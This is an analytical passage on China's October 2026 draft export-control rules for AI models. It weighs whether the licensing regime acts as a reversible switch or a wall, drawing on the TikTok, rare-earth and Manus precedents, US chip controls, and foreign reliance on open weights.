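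Catherine Thorbecke made much the same argument in The Straits Times on October 23, 2026, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*. Thorbecke wrote that China had spent nearly two years making the world dependent on its cheap, open models, and that the draft was now raising fears that Beijing would cut off access. In her view, Beijing "isn’t shutting off the outflow now" but is making clear that it can. She expected a cut-off to hurt foreign start-ups and research institutions even more than the Chinese AI industry. Newspapers often reprint each other's columns, so it is safer to count the two pieces as one argument than as two independent judgments.

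A day later, *China won't stop its AI from going global* reached a milder conclusion, that Beijing wants to keep control over how the technology is exported but is not necessarily trying to stop its models from spreading. That claim is easier to defend, because a government can supervise exports closely without planning to halt them.

### The case for a switch

To work as a switch, the regime must let officials stop an export quickly and allow it again when they change their minds. A wall would block the export regardless of who the buyer was or how well the two governments were getting along.

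Under the rules, most AI technology stays free to export, foreigners may use restricted models through an API, and the ministries promise automatic licences for open-source releases. A government that wanted to keep its models at home would be unlikely to offer quick licences for publishing weights, because that is the kind of export it can control least afterwards.

Even an automatic licence has to be issued, though, and officials could stop issuing it. Most developers might notice no difference until then.

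Registration also helps officials choose what to stop. MOFCOM can learn from the forms, for example, that three Chinese developers supply the same foreign bank, or that most of one country's orders are for a single model. It could then hold up one sale and leave the rest alone. This works only for private deals. Officials can't let Brazil download published weights while blocking India, so they must either allow an open model's release or stop it for everyone.

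Two other features give the ministries less power than they appear to. MOFCOM can issue notices requiring registration in more cases, which lets officials see more but doesn't let them block anything. The top-10 test brings new leading models under control without an amendment to the list, but the ministries don't fully determine which models meet it, because a competitor's release can push a Chinese model out of the top ten. They have influence over the test because they haven't said which rankings count.

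Developers tend to release a model's weights some days after announcing it, which gives officials time to act. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and released the weights on July 27. The gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro was about 12 days. Officials who disliked what they saw at a similar launch would have more than a week to stop the release of the weights. If a developer published the weights on launch day, officials would have only the time between registration and release.

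### TikTok: a licence that took five years to matter

The August 2020 restriction on recommendation technology made the sale of TikTok's American business depend on a licence rather than forbidding it. The restriction took effect on the day the ministries published it, which shows that China can switch on this kind of control immediately.

It is harder to say whether the restriction stopped the sale. American courts blocked parts of the Trump administration's campaign against the app that autumn, and the Biden administration dropped the campaign in 2021. The pressure on ByteDance to sell had eased before MOFCOM publicly refused anything.

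The restriction became more important in March 2023, when MOFCOM said that selling TikTok would involve exporting technology and would need a licence, and that China would firmly oppose a forced sale. In 2024 the US Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok or see it banned. The two governments agreed on the outline of a deal in September 2025, and a joint venture took over the American business in January 2026. ByteDance kept just under 20% of the venture and licensed its recommendation algorithm to it.

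China could let this happen without taking the technology off the list, because restricted technology can be exported with the government's consent. This makes TikTok the closest precedent for large AI models, which the draft would put on the same restricted list. The precedent is not encouraging for companies, since ByteDance first applied for a licence in September 2020 and the deal closed more than five years later, on terms the two governments negotiated.

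### Rare earths and batteries: off after 29 days

On October 9, 2025, MOFCOM announced export controls on additional rare earths, on technology and equipment for processing them, and on some lithium batteries and battery materials. It also claimed authority over certain goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. *Heads you win, tails I lose*, in India's World, describes the move as targeting the whole world as well as the United States. Donald Trump threatened more tariffs and controls on critical software, then reached a deal with Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, on October 30.

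On November 7, 2025, MOFCOM suspended the October controls it had announced 29 days earlier. The suspension was to last until November 10, 2026. The battery controls had been due to start on November 8, 2025, so they never took effect.

This is the clearest case of China turning export controls on and then off for diplomatic reasons. China can still bring back the suspended rules, and the suspension did not affect the controls it imposed on seven other rare earths in April 2025. Those earlier controls may also have influenced Washington. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman have suggested that China's rare-earth controls prompted the Trump administration to freeze export controls aimed at China, according to India's World.

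The suspension was due to end on November 10, 2026, but a week later press reports still described a deadline for a US–China minerals deal as approaching. This suggests that the controls had not simply come back into force, and that the two governments may have extended the pause while they negotiated. This evidence is weak, but the case for a switch doesn't depend on it, because the 2025 reversal had already shown how quickly MOFCOM can suspend a control.

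AI models differ from magnets in how quickly a cut-off harms the customer. A motor factory uses up its magnets and has to stop when the next shipment fails to arrive, but a bank that has installed a Chinese model can run it for years without another delivery. The bank would suffer slowly, as its competitors moved to newer models and it missed corrections to its own.

The two regimes also differ legally. The rare-earth controls came under the Export Control Law, and MOFCOM suspended them by announcement. The ministries have removed entries from the Catalogue before, but in revisions that took months. They could probably find a quicker way to suspend an AI entry, but they may never need one, because granting more licences would have much the same effect.

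### Manus: stopping a deal that had already happened

Meta announced in December 2025 that it was buying Manus, a maker of popular AI agents, reportedly for more than $2 billion. A Chinese team had launched Manus in March 2025 and later moved its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore. In January 2026, MOFCOM said it would examine whether the purchase complied with Chinese rules, including those on technology exports. That spring the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency that runs security reviews of foreign investment, ruled against the purchase.

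The legal basis is less certain than the result. According to Agentic Phenomenology's *China AI · 2026-05-02* (2026), a minor source, the NDRC found that the Chinese team had developed the core technology in China and that the Singapore company had not completed its legal separation from two affiliated companies in Beijing. The same source reports that the agency cited the rules on security review of foreign investment, the Catalogue and the rules on sending data abroad.

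The first of these would have been enough on its own. China's investment review rules let the government prohibit a purchase and, if the parties have already completed it, order them to sell the shares or assets and restore the situation that existed before it. The case therefore doesn't prove that the Catalogue can stop a takeover, though it does show that moving to Singapore doesn't necessarily put a company beyond Beijing's reach.

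Manus is a poor example of a switch. The government acted after the companies had announced their deal, and a prohibition of this kind is not obviously reversible. Meta's engineers also keep what they learned about the product in the meantime. But the case helps explain why the ministries included changes of control in Announcement No. 48. If a foreign company agreed today to buy a Chinese developer with technology on the draft list, MOFCOM should learn of the deal from a registration form before control passed.

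### A real wall for some technologies

The regime will be a wall for the 14 technologies that the ministries intend to prohibit, because no licence will be available for them once the prohibition is adopted. A developer with a model trained on core data could not get a licence by finding a friendlier customer or waiting for relations with Washington to improve.

The wall covers a fairly small part of AI, because few companies make agents for national defence or train commercial models on state secrets. The ministries could also move an entry from one list to the other, although they would probably have to revise the Catalogue again.

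Some analysts have seen a much larger wall. In July, before the draft, Jamison (2026) wrote in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* that China appeared to be choosing to protect its advantage by restricting access to it. That conclusion was conditional on the accuracy of reports about the government's talks with leading AI companies. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the options in those talks went as far as barring developers from publicly releasing their most advanced models. In October, CNAS described the draft as a sign of a potential shift away from China's long support for open models, in a note titled "A Closing Door on Open Weights?"

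The draft is milder than the options from July, but it would give the ministries a new licensing power over open releases. It is therefore reasonable to think they could later use that power to stop such releases.

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, gives a more convincing account of what Beijing wants. Chinese policy has long insisted on both development and security, and in August Webster thought the government had not yet decided how to balance them for open models. Some observers had taken Xi's call for open source and sharing at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17 as a final decision in favour of open weights, but Webster pointed out that Xi's next point was about risk, security and control.

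The October draft lets the ministries put off that decision. Because it combines a licence requirement for the strongest models with a promise to grant most licences immediately, the ministries can favour openness this year and security next year without rewriting the rules. If Webster is right, the government may have created the switch more because it hasn't made up its mind than because it plans to cut off foreigners.

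### Routine risk management

MOFCOM presents the revision as a routine update, and Chinese state media have defended it on the same grounds. Analysts argued in Global Times that China once mainly imported technology and now exports it too, so it has to update the Catalogue to keep core technologies from leaking out. A researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences went further in a November 16 commentary for the paper's Chinese edition. Its title, *“出口壁垒”的帽子扣不到中国头上* (2026), rejects the charge that China is putting up export barriers. The researcher accused foreign media of exaggerating the controls and ignoring everything the government had left open, and pointed out that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and gone ahead.

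Those two registrations are good evidence that China has not stopped exports. They don't show how officials would behave in a dispute, because even if the regime is a switch, all exports would go through until officials turned it off.

The security concern seems genuine. AsiaOne reports that Anthropic's Mythos model worried Beijing by showing how much AI could strengthen cyberattacks. In September the United States and China set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI. The proposed ban on exporting malicious-code technology fits this concern well.

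The top-10 test is poorly suited to preventing misuse. A model that can help someone attack a power grid is as dangerous in eleventh place as in tenth, and it does not become safer because three American companies release something better. A rule aimed only at danger would set a fixed level of capability. MOFCOM could reply that there is little point in restricting a model once foreigners can get an equally good one elsewhere, which is a common principle in export control. That is a fair defence, but it means the ministries are considering China's position relative to its competitors as well as misuse.

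State media have also weakened the claim that the draft is routine maintenance. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) describes the draft as sending "a clear signal" of China's resolve to protect its security and core technologies, which is not usually a purpose of routine maintenance. Still, the official account and the switch reading can both be true, since a government can build a switch through ordinary legal procedure.

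### A counter to US controls

The timing supports the idea that Beijing wants something to bargain with. The ministries published the draft about a month before Xi and Trump were due to meet, and Washington was adding measures of its own. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) reported on November 17 that the United States had tightened controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres outside China.

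Earlier signs came from solar power. In April 2026, OdishaBytes' *Beijing Retaliates Against US Curbs; Forces AI Chip Swap, Bars US-Israel Software* reported that the Chinese government had held early talks with solar equipment makers about limiting exports of their best technology to the United States. Mazur, an analyst at the consultancy Trivium China, expected Beijing to look harder for choke points as the United States reduced its dependence on Chinese minerals. Six months after the report, 12 solar technologies appeared in the draft.

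Bargaining also makes more sense if the other side is willing to trade. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, says US technology controls could move toward a transactional approach to China or toward strict enforcement, but that a middle path is more likely than either. As long as Washington might exchange one control for another, Beijing has a reason to hold some of its own in reserve.

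The AI entries would make a poor threat against the United States, however. American critics such as Sharma already worry about dependence on Chinese models. If China withheld its next models, some American start-ups would lose a cheap option, but OpenAI and Anthropic would face less competition. Much of the harm would fall on developers in countries such as India or Brazil, whose governments have little to offer in a dispute over chips. Solar manufacturing technology gives Beijing more leverage because American companies cannot easily get it elsewhere.

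There is also no public sign that China has offered to soften or drop the draft in return for anything. The rare-earth case shows that China could do so later, whatever the ministries intended when they wrote the draft.

### Gathering information, or making companies hold back

MOFCOM gives collecting information as one reason for temporary registration, but the timing suggests it isn't the only one. Companies could report the same details after each export, as they already do for many kinds of statistics. Officials instead ask for the forms beforehand, when they can still act on them. The draft would also replace registration with licensing, which goes well beyond collecting information. The information is better understood as something officials need to use the switch than as an alternative explanation for the rule.

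Last, the rule may work by making companies cautious, so officials rarely have to stop anyone. A small developer that can't tell whether its model is in the top ten may drop a foreign deal without asking. The government would then get much of the effect of a ban without issuing one, and companies would have no refusal to challenge in court.

The best available testimony suggests the opposite. Companies can find a written rule with numerical limits less frightening than an unwritten one. The start-up founder quoted by 财联社 said companies had held back abroad before the draft, but thought the new procedure would make it easier to win small and medium-sized customers overseas, where Chinese models already compete well on running costs.

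One founder's optimism is weak evidence, and this kind of deterrence would be hard to detect even if it were common. The Manus decision may also have frightened entrepreneurs more than any registration requirement could, because it showed that the government would act against an acquisition the companies had already announced.

### What Beijing can't switch off

Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Anyone with enough computing power can keep running the model, modify it and pass it on. Khawam concludes that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. For China, the obvious chokepoint is just before publication.

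Sharma sees a different source of power over foreign users in their dependence on the products and services that Chinese companies sell around the weights. In this account, the companies are repeating Huawei's telecoms strategy by giving the weights away and profiting from that dependence. A customer that relies on a Chinese cloud is much easier to cut off than one that has only downloaded the weights.

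The October regime would be of little use for that kind of cut-off, because MOFCOM has excluded online access to models from the controls. The table shows what foreign users depend on and what officials could do about it.

| What the foreign user has | Could Beijing stop it under this regime? | Effect on the user |
|---|---|---|
| Weights already downloaded | No | None at first, then an ageing model |
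| The next version of an open model | Yes, if it is on the list and not yet public | Everyone abroad misses the new version |
| A private licence with promised updates | Yes, for the updates | The installed version keeps running |
| Access through an API | No, it would need another legal power | Immediate loss of service |
| A planned purchase of a Chinese developer | Yes, if its technology is banned or it is refused a licence; investment review is the more direct tool | The deal fails or stalls |

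The regime therefore gives Beijing power mainly over models that have not yet been released, and very little over those that have. That power is still considerable because AI models quickly become outdated. Moonshot replaced Kimi K3 with a better version about three months after publishing K3's weights. A start-up that builds its product on a Chinese model expects such improvements and would fall behind without them.

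Using the switch would also be expensive for China. *A view from DC*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, argues that Beijing cannot afford the computing power to serve the world's AI users from its own data centres. With open weights, users abroad supply the computers and pay for the electricity. If China stopped publishing weights and offered only online access, its companies would have to supply that computing power themselves while the United States is trying to keep them from using advanced chips inside or outside China.

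Customers may react before they know whether the regime is a switch or a wall. They had a warning in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its latest models. Lawfare, an American site on law and security, describes this as the first time Washington had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips. The next day Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model under a permissive licence and advertised borderless access. A day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own open model, based on Alibaba's Qwen. Sakana, a Japanese lab, promoted its new model as free of the risk of export controls.

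None of these organisations could have built a model in a day or two, so the American order changed their timing and advertising more than their products. The damage to trust outlasted the order. After Washington had reversed it, executives told Politico that the episode might still undercut the US government's campaign to sell American AI abroad, IAPP reports.

Chinese developers gained customers' attention then because they seemed to offer protection from a government that could turn models off. The October draft makes that protection harder to promise. A cautious company could start testing an alternative even if Beijing never refuses a licence, and each company that leaves makes the switch less useful. Open weights reduce the problem, because a customer that already has the files is at less risk than one that rents access, and may see less reason to leave.

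Commentators in smaller countries were drawing this conclusion before the draft appeared. In August, Jaipragas (2026) wrote in *Open or closed AI?* that both powers had shown they might shut off their best models to the rest of the world, and that smaller states should refuse to pick a side early. *India Must Build AI Choice, Not AI Dependence*, published by India's World, advised India to become "source-agnostic", meaning able to switch suppliers regardless of their country. For an Indian company that uses Kimi, this would mean keeping a copy of the weights it depends on and making sure its software also works with a model from another country.

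### Reactions since October 16

Chinese developers have continued to publish. On October 20, four days after the duty to register took effect, DeepSeek open-sourced its entire internal inference framework, DeepInfer. An inference framework is software that runs a trained model efficiently, and a competitor abroad could learn a good deal from it. The release is among the headlines listed with 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026), which reported DeepSeek's registration two days later. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

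Investors do not seem to have been deterred either. DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion from Tencent and the battery maker CATL in the week of the registrations, according to Stan. Both are Chinese companies that know the government well and would have been negotiating long before October 16, so the investment is weak evidence of how foreign investors see the rule.

Some people in China asked whether the draft marked a change of policy. Yuyuan Tantian answered, in the post that 第一财经 summarised, that MOFCOM had explained what it would not control at greater length than what it would, and that the purpose was to draw boundaries. That fairly describes the ministry's answers, though Yuyuan Tantian is an account that exists partly to explain government policy.

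There is much less evidence from foreign users. According to AsiaOne, Yuyuan Tantian also reported that internet users overseas were urging other Chinese open-source developers to follow DeepSeek and MiniMax. Even if the account chose its examples fairly, people who comment online about free models matter less as customers than banks, hospitals and governments, which sign longer contracts and have more to lose. By early December, no such institution was widely reported to have dropped a Chinese model because of the draft, but seven weeks is a short time for a large organisation to change suppliers.

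A Chinese developer that withholds its best model's weights may be worried about a licence, but it may also want to charge for access or keep its methods from competitors. A future closed release is therefore not evidence that Beijing has started using the rule to restrict exports, unless the developer gives the rule as its reason.
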